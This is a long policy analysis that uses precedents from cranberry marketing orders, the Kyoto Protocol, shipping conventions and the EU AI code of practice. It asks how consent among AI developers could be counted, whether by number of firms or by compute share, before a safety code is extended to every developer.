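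Farmers told Capital Press that Ocean Spray had directed its growers to vote against the order. The cooperative called the outcome "a positive one for the cranberry industry". The vote by volume swung about 60 percentage points, as one would expect if a member with 70% of the crop changed its vote, although the published totals do not show who voted which way.

The growers seem to have voted individually, without a bloc ballot. The Oregon chairman, who had half of his crop under contract with Ocean Spray, said the decision was hard but he trusted the cooperative to spend the money better. Turner had opposed the order for years, partly because of the limits on the 2017 and 2018 crops. Ocean Spray had enough volume to save the order, but ending it also required a majority of the growers who voted. The cooperative won that majority by persuading growers, or at least by telling them what it wanted.

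Only 366 of the 944 growers who received ballots returned valid ones, according to USDA's *Cranberries Grown in Massachusetts, et al* (2024). The 73.5% who voted to end the order were therefore about 269 growers, or 28% of those who could have voted. USDA ended the order on 31 July 2024, citing both the vote and the Secretary's separate power to end an order that no longer serves its purpose. Three of the five comments on the decision opposed it, saying the programme was valuable to small businesses.

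Ocean Spray, the largest member, needed the joint programme least. Harry Kaiser, a Cornell economist who evaluated the committee's promotions on its behalf, found that each dollar spent returned $7.70. He also noted that Ocean Spray's own marketing budget was far bigger than the committee's. Small handlers had no comparable budget. At 28 cents a barrel, a cooperative with 70% of an eight-million-barrel crop would account for about $1.6 million a year in charges, and part of the benefit would go to its competitors.

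### A developer with more than half of the weight

No AI laboratory is yet in Ocean Spray's position, since the largest has 28.4% of the five laboratories' compute. But suppose one grew to 67% and the other four had 8.25% each. If the law required signatories to hold two-thirds of the compute, the largest laboratory could write a safety code, sign it alone and have the government impose it on its four rivals.

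A rule that accepted either measure would create a different problem, because two rival codes could both pass. The dominant developer could qualify one code with its compute, and the other four firms could qualify another with their numbers, since four of five is 80%. One code might let each company choose its own auditor, for example, while the other required a common one. The official would have to choose between them on some basis other than the count.

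A rule requiring two-thirds of both firms and compute would force the dominant developer to win over three of its four rivals. It would also give that developer a sole veto, which is a serious defect if its models are the most dangerous. Counting firms alone avoids both problems, and the other four could bind the largest. But a rule that the largest developer has rejected may not work at its scale, so the official would need to examine the developer's reasons carefully.

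A legislature that still wanted to weight votes by compute could cap each firm's share, but it would have to define the cap as a share of the votes counted after the reduction. If the law simply counted the dominant developer's 67% as 30%, the total would shrink to 63%, and the developer would still have 48% of the votes. To leave it with 30%, the law would have to cut its weight to about 14, against the others' combined 33. The cap also has to fit the approval threshold, because a firm with 30% of the votes cannot block a two-thirds vote alone but can block one that requires 80%. With five firms, a 20% cap is the same as one vote each.

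Any cap gives a company a reason to split into several. A sensible law would count companies under common control as one voter, but it should not copy the rule that lets a cooperative vote on behalf of growers under contract. In AI, that rule could let a cloud company vote on behalf of the laboratories that rent its chips.

Where several groups have a stake, they can also vote separately. USDA's *Tart Cherry Growers and Processors Vote to Continue the Federal Marketing Order* (2026) reports that 62.7% of the growers and 69.6% of the processors who voted supported continuing the order. Developers and cloud companies could also vote separately, but each additional group whose consent the law requires could veto the result.

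Reserved seats would be more useful on a body that drafts the code than in the count of signatures. For example, the dominant developer might have three seats, the other four developers one each, and the public two. If a proposal needed six of the nine votes, the dominant developer would need at least one rival's vote to pass it, even with the support of both public members. It could not block a proposal alone, because the other members would have six votes. The reserved seats would be less useful if a rival depended on the dominant developer for computing power.

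Having seats on a drafting body does not prevent others from abolishing it. Ocean Spray's growers could vote to abolish the whole committee, including the independents' six seats. If a statute let developers end a code by a vote weighted by compute, a company with most of the compute could end it whenever it became inconvenient. It would be safer to let the agency decide, and to require it to hear the smaller developers first and give reasons.

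## The Kyoto Protocol and the power to block

Ocean Spray could block a vote on the cranberry order because it had most of the crop. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, Russia could do the same with 17.4% of the emissions that counted. It gained this power only in 2001, when the United States refused to join.

A treaty enters into force once enough countries have ratified (formally accepted) it. Unlike extension, entry into force binds only the countries that have ratified. But the treaty's drafters face the same choices of electorate, weight and level.

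### Article 25 and the American refusal

Under Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Collection, the treaty would take effect 90 days after two conditions were met. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, and the industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The test for the number of countries was met with little trouble in May 2002, when Iceland became the 55th to ratify, according to Akarinohon's *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. The emissions test was not met until late 2004. Governments knew in advance how much each industrialised country's ratification would count, because the UN climate convention's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (UNFCCC, 1997) includes a table of their shares of emissions.

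While every country was still willing, no member could block the treaty alone, because that required a share of more than 45%. The American refusal left at most 63.9%, 8.9 points above the threshold, so any remaining member with more than 8.9% could then block it.

| Country or group | Share of 1990 emissions | Could block alone at first | After the US refused (more than 8.9%) | With Australia out too (more than 6.8%) |
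|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | No | Already out | Already out |
| The 15 EU states together | 24.2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | 17.4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 8.5% | No | No | Yes |
| Germany alone | 7.4% | No | No | Yes |
| Australia | 2.1% | No | No | Already out |

Japan missed a veto by about a third of a percentage point, and could have blocked the treaty with only Bulgaria's help. Australia did not ratify until December 2007, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*, and without it Japan and Germany would each have had a veto too. But Japan and the EU states ratified in 2002 and so gave up whatever leverage they had. Russia waited, and the industrialised countries other than Russia, Australia and the United States had only 44.4% between them, too little to bring the treaty into force without it.

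The choice of 1990 also helped Russia, because its weight still reflected Soviet output even though its industry had since shrunk drastically. The Paris Agreement of 2015 keeps both thresholds of 55, but its Article 21, quoted in Lewik's *Total global greenhouse gas emissions*, counts the whole world's emissions and uses the most recent figures that governments had reported.

The Kyoto Protocol's 55% rule still counted US emissions in the total after the United States refused to ratify. Without them, Russia would have had 27.2% of the total and the EU 37.9%, and neither could have blocked the agreement alone. But a rule that excluded every member that refused would hardly be a threshold, because only members that agreed would remain in the total.

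The same thing could happen among the five large AI laboratories. If each has one vote and the rule requires four, a single refusal means that any one of the other four can block alone. A firm that expects a rival to refuse therefore has a reason to sign last. With a threshold of three votes, two firms would have to refuse before any of the others gained a veto. Weighting votes by compute doesn't avoid the problem, because with a two-thirds threshold, a refusal by SpaceXAI, the smallest laboratory, would give OpenAI and Google DeepMind a veto each.

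### Russia's trade deal

In early 2004 Russia still needed the EU's agreement to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). Carnegie Endowment (2004) called Kyoto a "big, valuable card" in those talks. The EU objected that cheap gas gave Russian exporters of metals and chemicals an unfair advantage, and the previous October it had set six conditions, all about the energy market, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. According to the Carnegie article, the natural compromise would be for Russia to raise its domestic gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years.

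The EU and Russia settled on 21 May. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that the EU had dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, and that Russia had promised to move ahead with ratification. European Sources Online adds that Russia got until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory.

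It is less certain whether Russia obtained these terms because of its veto. Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* quotes President Vladimir Putin as saying that the two issues were not linked, but also that the EU had "met us halfway" on the WTO and that this was bound to affect Russia's position on Kyoto. Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) took him to be linking them, and noted that he would not guarantee ratification. India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* quotes Christopher Weafer, a strategist at a Moscow bank who followed the negotiations closely but did not take part in them, as saying that Russia had "clearly traded" its support.

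Any bargain made in May wasn't final. The Los Angeles Times article *Russia Takes First Steps Toward Joining Kyoto Treaty* reports that in September one of Putin's aides was still arranging for experts to review a report against ratification. But a supporter of the treaty who attended the meeting thought Putin was coming to support it.

Russia also had a good reason to ratify without any trade concessions. Its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen far below it. According to fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto*, it could profit by selling the resulting carbon credits to countries over their limits. Russia could still have bargained, because a country that would gain from a treaty can threaten to block it if the others can't be sure that it is bluffing. The timing and Putin's own remarks make it likely that the veto improved Russia's trade terms.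 How much it improved them is unclear, since the EU might have given way on gas prices anyway.

Russia did not ask for a weaker climate target in these talks. An AI developer with a veto over a safety code could similarly seek no changes to the code and instead ask for a government contract, or for officials to drop an investigation. Someone who read only the code would not know what the developer had received for signing it.

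Not all the countries that ratified the protocol stayed committed to it. Canada later withdrew, and Japan and Russia would not extend their commitments beyond 2012 unless all the key emitters joined, according to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*.

### Five firms and the cost of restraint

Nearly all environmental treaties have a clause like Article 25. *Flexible Integration* (Harstad 2006) cites a list of 297 such treaties, of which only nine don't require a minimum level of participation. Economists explain these clauses as a remedy for free-riding.

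Suppose each of five AI firms can restrain itself, perhaps by holding back every new model until outsiders have tested it. Restraint costs the firm *c* and gives every firm, including itself, a benefit *b*, where *b* is less than *c*. If *k* firms restrain themselves, each of them gets

*k* × *b* − *c*

and each of the others gets *k* × *b*.

Let *c* be 10 and *b* be 4. A firm that holds back alone gets 4 − 10, a loss of 6. Its restraint lowers its own payoff by the same 6 whatever the others do, so no firm holds back, although each would gain 10 if all five did.

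Joining a group of *k* firms is better than having no agreement if *k* is greater than *c* ÷ *b*, which is 2.5 here. The smallest worthwhile group therefore has three firms, each of which gets 2. But such a group would not last, because a member that left while the other two carried on would get 8.

A minimum participation clause removes this temptation by cancelling the agreement if fewer than three firms sign. With exactly three signatories, any one of them can cancel the agreement by withdrawing, but it then gets nothing. A fourth firm, however, gets 6 if it joins the three and 12 if it stays out, so it stays out.

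| Signatures the clause requires | Each signatory gets | Each firm outside gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Four | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| Five | 10 | (none outside) | 50 |

The argument also works for players of different sizes. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) proves that if each player's contribution is small enough relative to its reward, a group is stable when it reaches the threshold but would fall short if any member left. Five equal firms can form ten different groups of three, and all ten are stable. The theory therefore predicts that two firms will avoid contributing, but not which two. In *Not it*, McEvoy (2009) argues that players should hurry to opt out first, so that those still undecided have to contribute. His experimental subjects came closer to doing this when free riders did much better than members. A laboratory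 that loudly rejects a pledge in the pledge's first week may simply be trying to opt out before its rivals do.

Requiring all five signatures gives the best total and leaves nobody outside, but it gives every firm a veto. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, report that models with identical countries usually end with everyone taking part. In Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, the countries differ, and one with enough bargaining power over the clause can obtain a threshold that lets it stay out. The chance to stay out may also be why countries accept a threshold for treaties they do not plan to sign, a puzzle that Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) set out to explain in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*.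 In the table, a firm that expects to be the one outside would vote for a threshold of four. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of climate negotiators, reports that small countries with little bargaining power tend to prefer high requirements, so they seem to understand the danger that stronger countries will stay out.

If extension lets three signatures bind all five firms, no firm can get 12 by staying out. A firm whose signature is decisive gets 10 by signing and nothing by refusing, and any other firm gets the same whether it signs or not. The firms can then achieve with three signatures what a treaty could achieve only with five, and no firm has a veto at the start.

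This result depends on every firm gaining from the rule. If restraint cost one of them 30, it would lose 10 when the government bound it. Harstad models such differences between members. He shows that any rule that treats members alike, and never responds to more support by reducing participation, amounts to setting two thresholds for support. Below the lower threshold, the project does not go ahead. Between the two, only volunteers take part, and above the higher one, everybody must. The higher threshold is in effect an extension rule. It should be low if each participant greatly benefits the others, and high if members' costs and benefits vary widely. Both descriptions fit frontier AI, so the model doesn't settle how high the threshold should be.

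Harstad finds that a simple majority is the best rule when the only options are that everybody takes part or nobody does. With five laboratories, that would be three. But the members in his model are all the same size, and their preferences are spread evenly around the average. The model also leaves out the value of signatures as evidence that firms can comply, and four signatures are better evidence than three.

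### Forty-four named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 uses no weights. It will take effect only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the final talks and had nuclear reactors. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

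That leaves 35 of the 44, or just under 80%. Requiring all 44 made some sense, because a test ban without the United States and China would achieve much less, and because unanimity prevents free-riding when every member prefers the agreement to having none. A government that wants to keep the option of testing does not, so it has no reason to give way. Each of the 44 has a veto, including North Korea, the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

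A statute that named the five AI laboratories and required all their signatures would have the same defect. The list could also go out of date, as such a list nearly would have when xAI became part of SpaceX. If a named firm closed, nobody could meet the condition until the legislature amended the statute. Unanimity is even harder to justify for extension than for a treaty, because extension is meant to bind firms that have not agreed.

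### A minimum number of blockers

In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, a proposal normally needs the support of 55% of the states, or 15, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under the Treaty on European Union, states with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the population, but they cannot block a law that the other 24 states support.

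Legislators could add a similar provision to a test weighted by compute. Suppose signatories need two-thirds of the five laboratories' compute, but firms that refuse can block extension only if a minimum number of them do so. The median estimates for the end of 2025 would give the following results.

| Minimum number of refusing firms | Signatures that are enough | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Any four firms, or OpenAI and Google DeepMind with either Anthropic or Meta | Eight of the ten possible pairs, and any three firms |
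| Three | Any three firms | Any three firms |

Requiring at least two laboratories to block would change nothing on those medians, because no laboratory has more than a third of the compute. It would matter if one laboratory grew past a third, or if officials overestimated its share, because the other four could still bind it. It would also remove the two single-laboratory vetoes that an 80% compute threshold would create. The requirement is a safeguard with little downside for any weighted test.

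Requiring two firms to refuse before they can block is less effective against firms that depend on each other. Google DeepMind would need only one ally, and its parent supplies chips to Anthropic. The Kyoto problem also remains, because after a refusal by OpenAI, any of the other four firms, even SpaceXAI, could block by refusing too.

With a minimum of three firms, one refusal no longer gives any other firm a veto. But the compute test then has no effect, because any three firms can extend the code or block its extension. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, with 46% of the compute, could bind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That would be hard to defend if the code capped training compute, because the three could be voting for a limit that only the other two would reach.

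The Council's rule is milder because the Council has more members. Four states are 15% of its membership, but 15% of five developers is less than one developer. With five developers, a minimum of two requires 40% to refuse, and a minimum of three requires 60%.

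## Shipping conventions and the counting of foreign fleets

The Kyoto Protocol assigned each country the emissions from its own territory, which was simple because power stations stay in one place. A ship is harder to assign to a country, since a Greek company can buy it from a Chinese yard, register it in Liberia and run it between Brazil and the Netherlands. Several shipping treaties weight countries' consent by the size of their merchant fleets, so the drafters had to decide which country such a ship belongs to.

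### Flags and owners

Shipping conventions count each ship under its flag state, the country that registers it. Every merchant ship must have one, as the British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) explain. This makes some sense because the flag state certifies the ship and would have to enforce a new rule on it. But Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run open registers, which accept foreign owners on easy terms in return for fees. The ten largest open registers hold 55% of world tonnage, according to *SSMR Vol. 08*, a review by the German shipping institute ISL.

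*Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), gives the size of fleets at the start of 2026 as the weight they can carry. The shares below are fractions of the world total, 2.51 billion tonnes.

| Largest registers | Share | Largest owners | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 17.7% | Greece | 15.8% |
| Panama | 13.9% | China | 15.0% |
| Marshall Islands | 12.7% | Japan | 9.7% |

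Companies in the United Arab Emirates own 2.4% of the world's shipping capacity, but 97.4% of that share sails under foreign flags, according to Gulf News' *With 1,683 ships and nearly 60 million tonnes of carrying capacity* (2026).

Shipowners can leave a register if they dislike its policies. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) reports that Panama's fleet shrank by 15% in the first eight months of 2026, from 230.5 million to 196 million gross tons. Gross tonnage, the unit used in the treaties, measures a ship's volume. Panama had stopped accepting older tankers and bulk carriers. It had also removed a Hong Kong company's operators from two canal ports, after which Chinese authorities scrutinised Panamanian ships more closely and some Chinese leasing companies required ships to change flag as a condition of finance. Panama lost almost 2% of world tonnage,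 and the same amount of weight under the treaties, in a dispute unrelated to them.

Flag weights also affect current negotiations. Governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, have been arguing over a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. States with more than half of registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the United States claimed the support of Liberia and Panama for considering alternatives. Those two registries hold roughly 28% of gross tonnage, more than half of what objectors would need. The plan cannot pass before 2027, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions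 rules until at least 2027* (2026).

A US-based company runs Liberia's ship register, which earns the country only about $30 million a year. Liberia probably has a stronger interest in keeping the register's customers than in any particular rule, so its consent may reflect what shipowners want more than what Liberians want.

### Thirty-five percent of a moving total

Ships take on ballast water for stability and often release it, with any organisms in it, on the other side of the world. The IMO's Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires ships to treat or manage that water. Under Article 18, quoted by the ship-classification society ABS (2015), the convention would take effect 12 months after at least 30 states, with combined fleets of at least 35% of the world's gross tonnage, had joined. As with Kyoto, the required number of states was easier to reach than the required share.

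Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana joined in November 2015, bringing the number of states to 47, but it was unclear whether the convention had passed the second test. It had narrowly failed on the 2014 fleet data, but newer, partly unverified data suggested that it might have narrowly passed. IMO (2015) explained that some members had gained ships since June and others had lost them, so the Secretary-General asked the data supplier to check each country's fleet as it stood on the day that country joined. In January, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* confirmed that the total was too low. ECO Magazine later reported the verified figure, and Seatrade Maritime reported that Indonesia's fleet turned out to be smaller than documented.

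| Stage | States | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015, on 2014 data | 47 | 34.07% |
| January 2016, provisional | 47 | At most 34.56% |
| Verified for 31 December 2015 | 47 | 34.35% |
| March 2016, after Belgium joined | 48 | 34.82% |
| Later in 2016, just before Peru joined | 50 | 34.81% |
| After Peru joined | 51 | 34.87% |
| September 2016, after Finland joined | 52 | 35.14% |

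Between Belgium's accession and Peru's, two more states joined and the total fell by a hundredth of a point. The total then rose by 0.27 points when Finland joined, about twice what Lloyd's Register, another classification society, had expected Finland to add in March, according to *Ballast Water Management Convention edges closer* (2016). The rest of the increase presumably came from changes in other fleets or from corrected data. Panama, then the world's largest register, remained outside the convention throughout this period, though its accession alone would have met the tonnage threshold.

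The arithmetic is simple. If the members have a share *s* of the world fleet, their fleets grow by *p* and the world fleet grows by *w*, the new share is

*s* × (1 + *p*) ÷ (1 + *w*)

The members started at 34.87%. With the world fleet growing by 3.4%, they would have reached 35% without any new signature if their own fleets had grown by 3.8%. A few owners moving ships to members' flags could have had the same effect.

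The shipping figures stay current, but a government may not know when it signs whether its signature is decisive. Kyoto's fixed table of shares avoided this uncertainty but could not reflect later changes.

The problem would be far worse for computing power, which grows much faster than shipping. Suppose developers with 70% of the compute sign a code, and over the next year their capacity triples while everyone else's quadruples. Their share falls to 64%, below a two-thirds threshold, even though no developer has changed its position. A statute would have to specify whether the code stays in force. Treaties generally stay in force when members leave, and a safety code should probably survive a fall in its signatories' share, because developers could not plan around a rule that lapsed whenever an outsider opened a large data centre.

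### Ships, yards and the third measure

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships. Under Article 17, reproduced by i-law, it could take effect only once at least 15 states with 40% of the world's gross tonnage had joined. Those states also needed enough recycling capacity. IMO's *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention* explains that the tonnage each member recycled in its busiest year of the previous ten, added together, had to equal at least 3% of the members' combined fleets.

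The third measure makes sense because the ships and the yards are in different countries. Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Türkiye did 91.7% of the world's ship recycling in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), and none of them is among the five largest registers. The yards have to pay for safer working methods and proper disposal of waste. With only the first two measures, countries with many ships and no yards could have brought the convention into force without the countries that would bear most of its cost.

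The drafters' wording of the measure also suggests a practical purpose. Members' ships may go only to authorised yards, so the members need enough yards among them. At 3% a year, the yards could break up the whole fleet in about 33 years, which is longer than the 20 to 30 years UNCTAD gives for a ship's working life.

Bangladesh and Liberia both joined in June 2023 and so met the remaining conditions, with Bangladesh adding mainly yards and Liberia ships. gCaptain puts the 22 members' fleets at 45.81% of world tonnage and their recycling volume at 23.8 million gross tons, or 3.31% of those fleets. The requirement was therefore about 21.6 million gross tons. Counting each country's best year was crucial, because all the world's yards together recycled only about 6.3 million gross tons a year in both 2023 and 2024.

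The third test depended on the members' own fleets, so, oddly, it would have become harder to pass if a large register with no yards had joined. If a register of 100 million gross tons had done so just before the deadline was set, the requirement would have risen to about 24.6 million, and the convention would have failed the test. The Marshall Islands, which joined later, has a register twice that size.

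When the convention took effect on 26 June 2025, its 24 members had 57.15% of world tonnage, according to SWZ Maritime's *Hong Kong Convention for ship recycling enters into force* (2025). The third measure gave the governments of shipbreaking countries a say, but gave the workers no direct say. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a campaign group quoted in Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention*, complains that the convention will "serve the interests of shipping companies".

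An AI code that required outside tests could use a similar capacity condition. If the signatories release 40 models a year and each test takes a team three months, the code needs ten qualified teams before it can work. Starting with four would delay most releases or encourage careless testing, no matter how many developers had signed.

### "No more favourable treatment"

Both conventions also cover ships from countries that have not joined. Article 3 of the *International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* (2004) requires members to apply its rules to such ships as far as necessary to ensure they receive "no more favourable treatment". A port inspector in a member country can therefore hold every visiting ship to the same standard, whatever its flag.

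Britain had not ratified the convention when Finland's accession in 2016 met the conditions for it to take effect. Freeman pointed out in *Ballast Water Management* that many British ships would probably have to comply anyway to trade with members such as Germany and the Netherlands. British tonnage counted in the world total, which made the 35% threshold harder to reach, but the convention could take effect, and members could set conditions in their own ports, without Britain's consent.

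Consent is thus counted by flag, but ships of any flag must comply when they enter a member's port. This makes a low threshold easier to defend. A group with 35% of the world's ships would have a poor claim to legislate for the rest, but each member can reasonably decide which ships may enter its own harbours. The clause also reduces the reward for holding out, because an owner who switches to a non-member's flag must still comply when sailing to a member's port.

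Port inspections work less well for recycling rules. Inspectors can check a ballast system each time a ship visits a port, but a ship sent for scrapping makes no later visits. Offshore Energy calls flags of convenience a weak link because owners can use them to escape stricter oversight. The EU's recycling regulation is tougher than the Hong Kong Convention but has applied only to EU-flagged ships, so an owner could avoid it by changing the flag before the last voyage.

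Outsiders can fairly object that they had no vote on rules they must follow. Shipping conventions partly meet this objection, because every IMO member can take part in the negotiations and join the convention afterwards on the same terms. Domestic AI developers writing a code for their home market might offer foreign rivals neither opportunity. The shipping clause forbids treating outsiders better than members, and an AI statute that borrowed it should also forbid treating them worse.

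### Where an AI developer belongs

Governments already choose different tests for ships to suit their purposes. In April 2025 the US Trade Representative announced port fees for ships with Chinese owners or operators, and for many ships built in China, regardless of flag. A Greek-owned ship registered in Liberia could incur the fee because it was built in China.

Imagine a developer called Tarn. It is incorporated in Singapore, trains its models in a rented data centre in Norway and sells them mainly in Canada. A Japanese company owns most of its shares.

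| Test | Shipping equivalent | Tarn belongs to | How Tarn could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Flag | Singapore | Register a new company elsewhere |
| Parent company | Owner | Japan | Find a new majority shareholder |
| Location of the computing | None, since ships move | Norway | Rent chips in another country for the next training run |
| Sale in the market | Port of call | Canada | Stop selling there |

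Suppose Canada has two developers, each with 30 units of compute, which serve only Canadians. Both sign a safety code, and the law lets the government extend a code backed by developers with two-thirds of the industry's compute. Tarn, which has 40 units, refuses to sign. Under any of the first three tests, Tarn is foreign and consent is 60 out of 60. Under the sales test, consent is 60 out of 100, which is short of two-thirds, so Tarn alone can block the extension. If officials count only the compute that serves Canadian customers, and Tarn uses 4 of its 40 units for that, consent is 60 out of 64, or 94%.

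The flag's one advantage over all these variations is that each ship has only one, so the shares of all countries add up to 100%. If Singapore, Japan, Norway and Canada each chose a different test, all four might count Tarn, or none might. Counting AI firms by place of incorporation would avoid this, but it would also recreate the problem of open registers, since Tarn could move its legal home without moving any engineers or chips.

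Canada would probably do best to list the corporate groups that sell advanced models there and give each group one vote through its parent, which can commit the whole group. Tarn would then have one vote in three, which is not enough to block the code if adoption requires at least two-thirds of the votes. Canada could bind Tarn to the code as a condition of sale, even if Tarn had not voted for it.

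Selling a model in Canada gives Canadian officials a hold over it, but only after the training in Norway is over. Ports deal with a similar difficulty by making ships carry a ballast water record book, so that an inspector can see what the crew did at sea (IMO 2016). Canada could demand records of the training run and of any tests done during it. It would have no such hold over a model that Tarn never sold and used only for its own research. Of the four countries, only Norway, where the chips are, could send somebody to inspect the machines running that model.

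## The EU code of practice, foreign developers and open-weight models

The European Union has faced most of the same difficulties as the imaginary Tarn since July 2025, when it published a code of practice for general-purpose AI and invited developers from any country to sign. Three of the five large American laboratories accepted the whole code, xAI accepted one chapter, and Meta refused. None of the leading Chinese developers has signed.

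### Three chapters and a shrinking list

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the code to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter helps companies set up a policy that respects EU copyright law. These two chapters are for every developer of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. One of its measures, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires those developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

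The Act's duties also apply to companies that do not sign the code. Signing mainly makes compliance easier to prove, and *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, notes that the Commission has announced stricter checks on companies that don't sign. A company that dislikes the duties may still sign to save itself trouble, so a signature is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe. Signatories still face official scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

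Article 56 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission give a code general validity without a minimum share of signatories. The Commission has instead endorsed this code as an adequate voluntary tool, and developers can rely on it until European technical standards arrive in August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

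In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. Kroet (2025) reports that the first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies. A statute that counted signatures would need a dated public register and a rule for signatories that merge, close or withdraw.

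### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. By August, however, it had signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and it later joined the White House accord and attended its signatories' meeting on 3 December.

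xAI's objections were to the chapters it left out. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called some of the requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It therefore has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Its signature on the White House accord fits this position, since the accord covers monitoring and audits but not copyright.

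The leading Chinese developers also did not sign the labelling code, though more than 180 organisations did. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, found that Lenovo, mainly a computer maker, was the only Chinese signatory. According to the article, signing European codes could lead Beijing to restrict the export of Chinese developers' best model weights, while staying out makes compliance more expensive and gives them less influence over the rules.

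The AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), though the Commission has not named them and a request does not imply wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was hiring 38 more people to monitor developers, and mentioned DeepSeek alongside OpenAI. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December), Mätzler concludes that the office now expects developers to have appointed a representative and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way.

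### Two totals from one code

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so consent to that chapter differs from consent to the whole code. The table covers the same 13 developers as the White House accord count that excludes Nvidia. The five Chinese companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi.

| Electorate | Signed the whole code | Signed the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| The five large American laboratories | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
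| The same five, weighted by compute used | 73.7% | 83.7% |
| Those five, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Those eight and the five Chinese developers | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

Under a rule requiring consent from four of the five laboratories, the Commission could extend the safety chapter to Meta, but not the other two chapters. Among the 13, signatories are a majority only if xAI is counted. If officials weighted the five by compute, both versions would pass a two-thirds test.

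The Commission's own totals, 21 and 22, are much less informative. Many of the 21 have probably never trained a model that the safety chapter covers. Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company, for example, and Black Forest Labs is known for image generators. Such companies give up nothing by accepting safety duties that will not apply to them, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Meta could carry out those duties. Counting them would also let companies with no frontier model outvote those that have one.

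The number of developers whose consent counts should be much larger for copyright and transparency, because those duties apply to small developers too. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set of the August requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If none of them had signed the code, the 21 full signatories were at most about 40% of the developers known to the Commission. The signatories could therefore be a respectable share of frontier developers but a minority of all developers with copyright and transparency duties.

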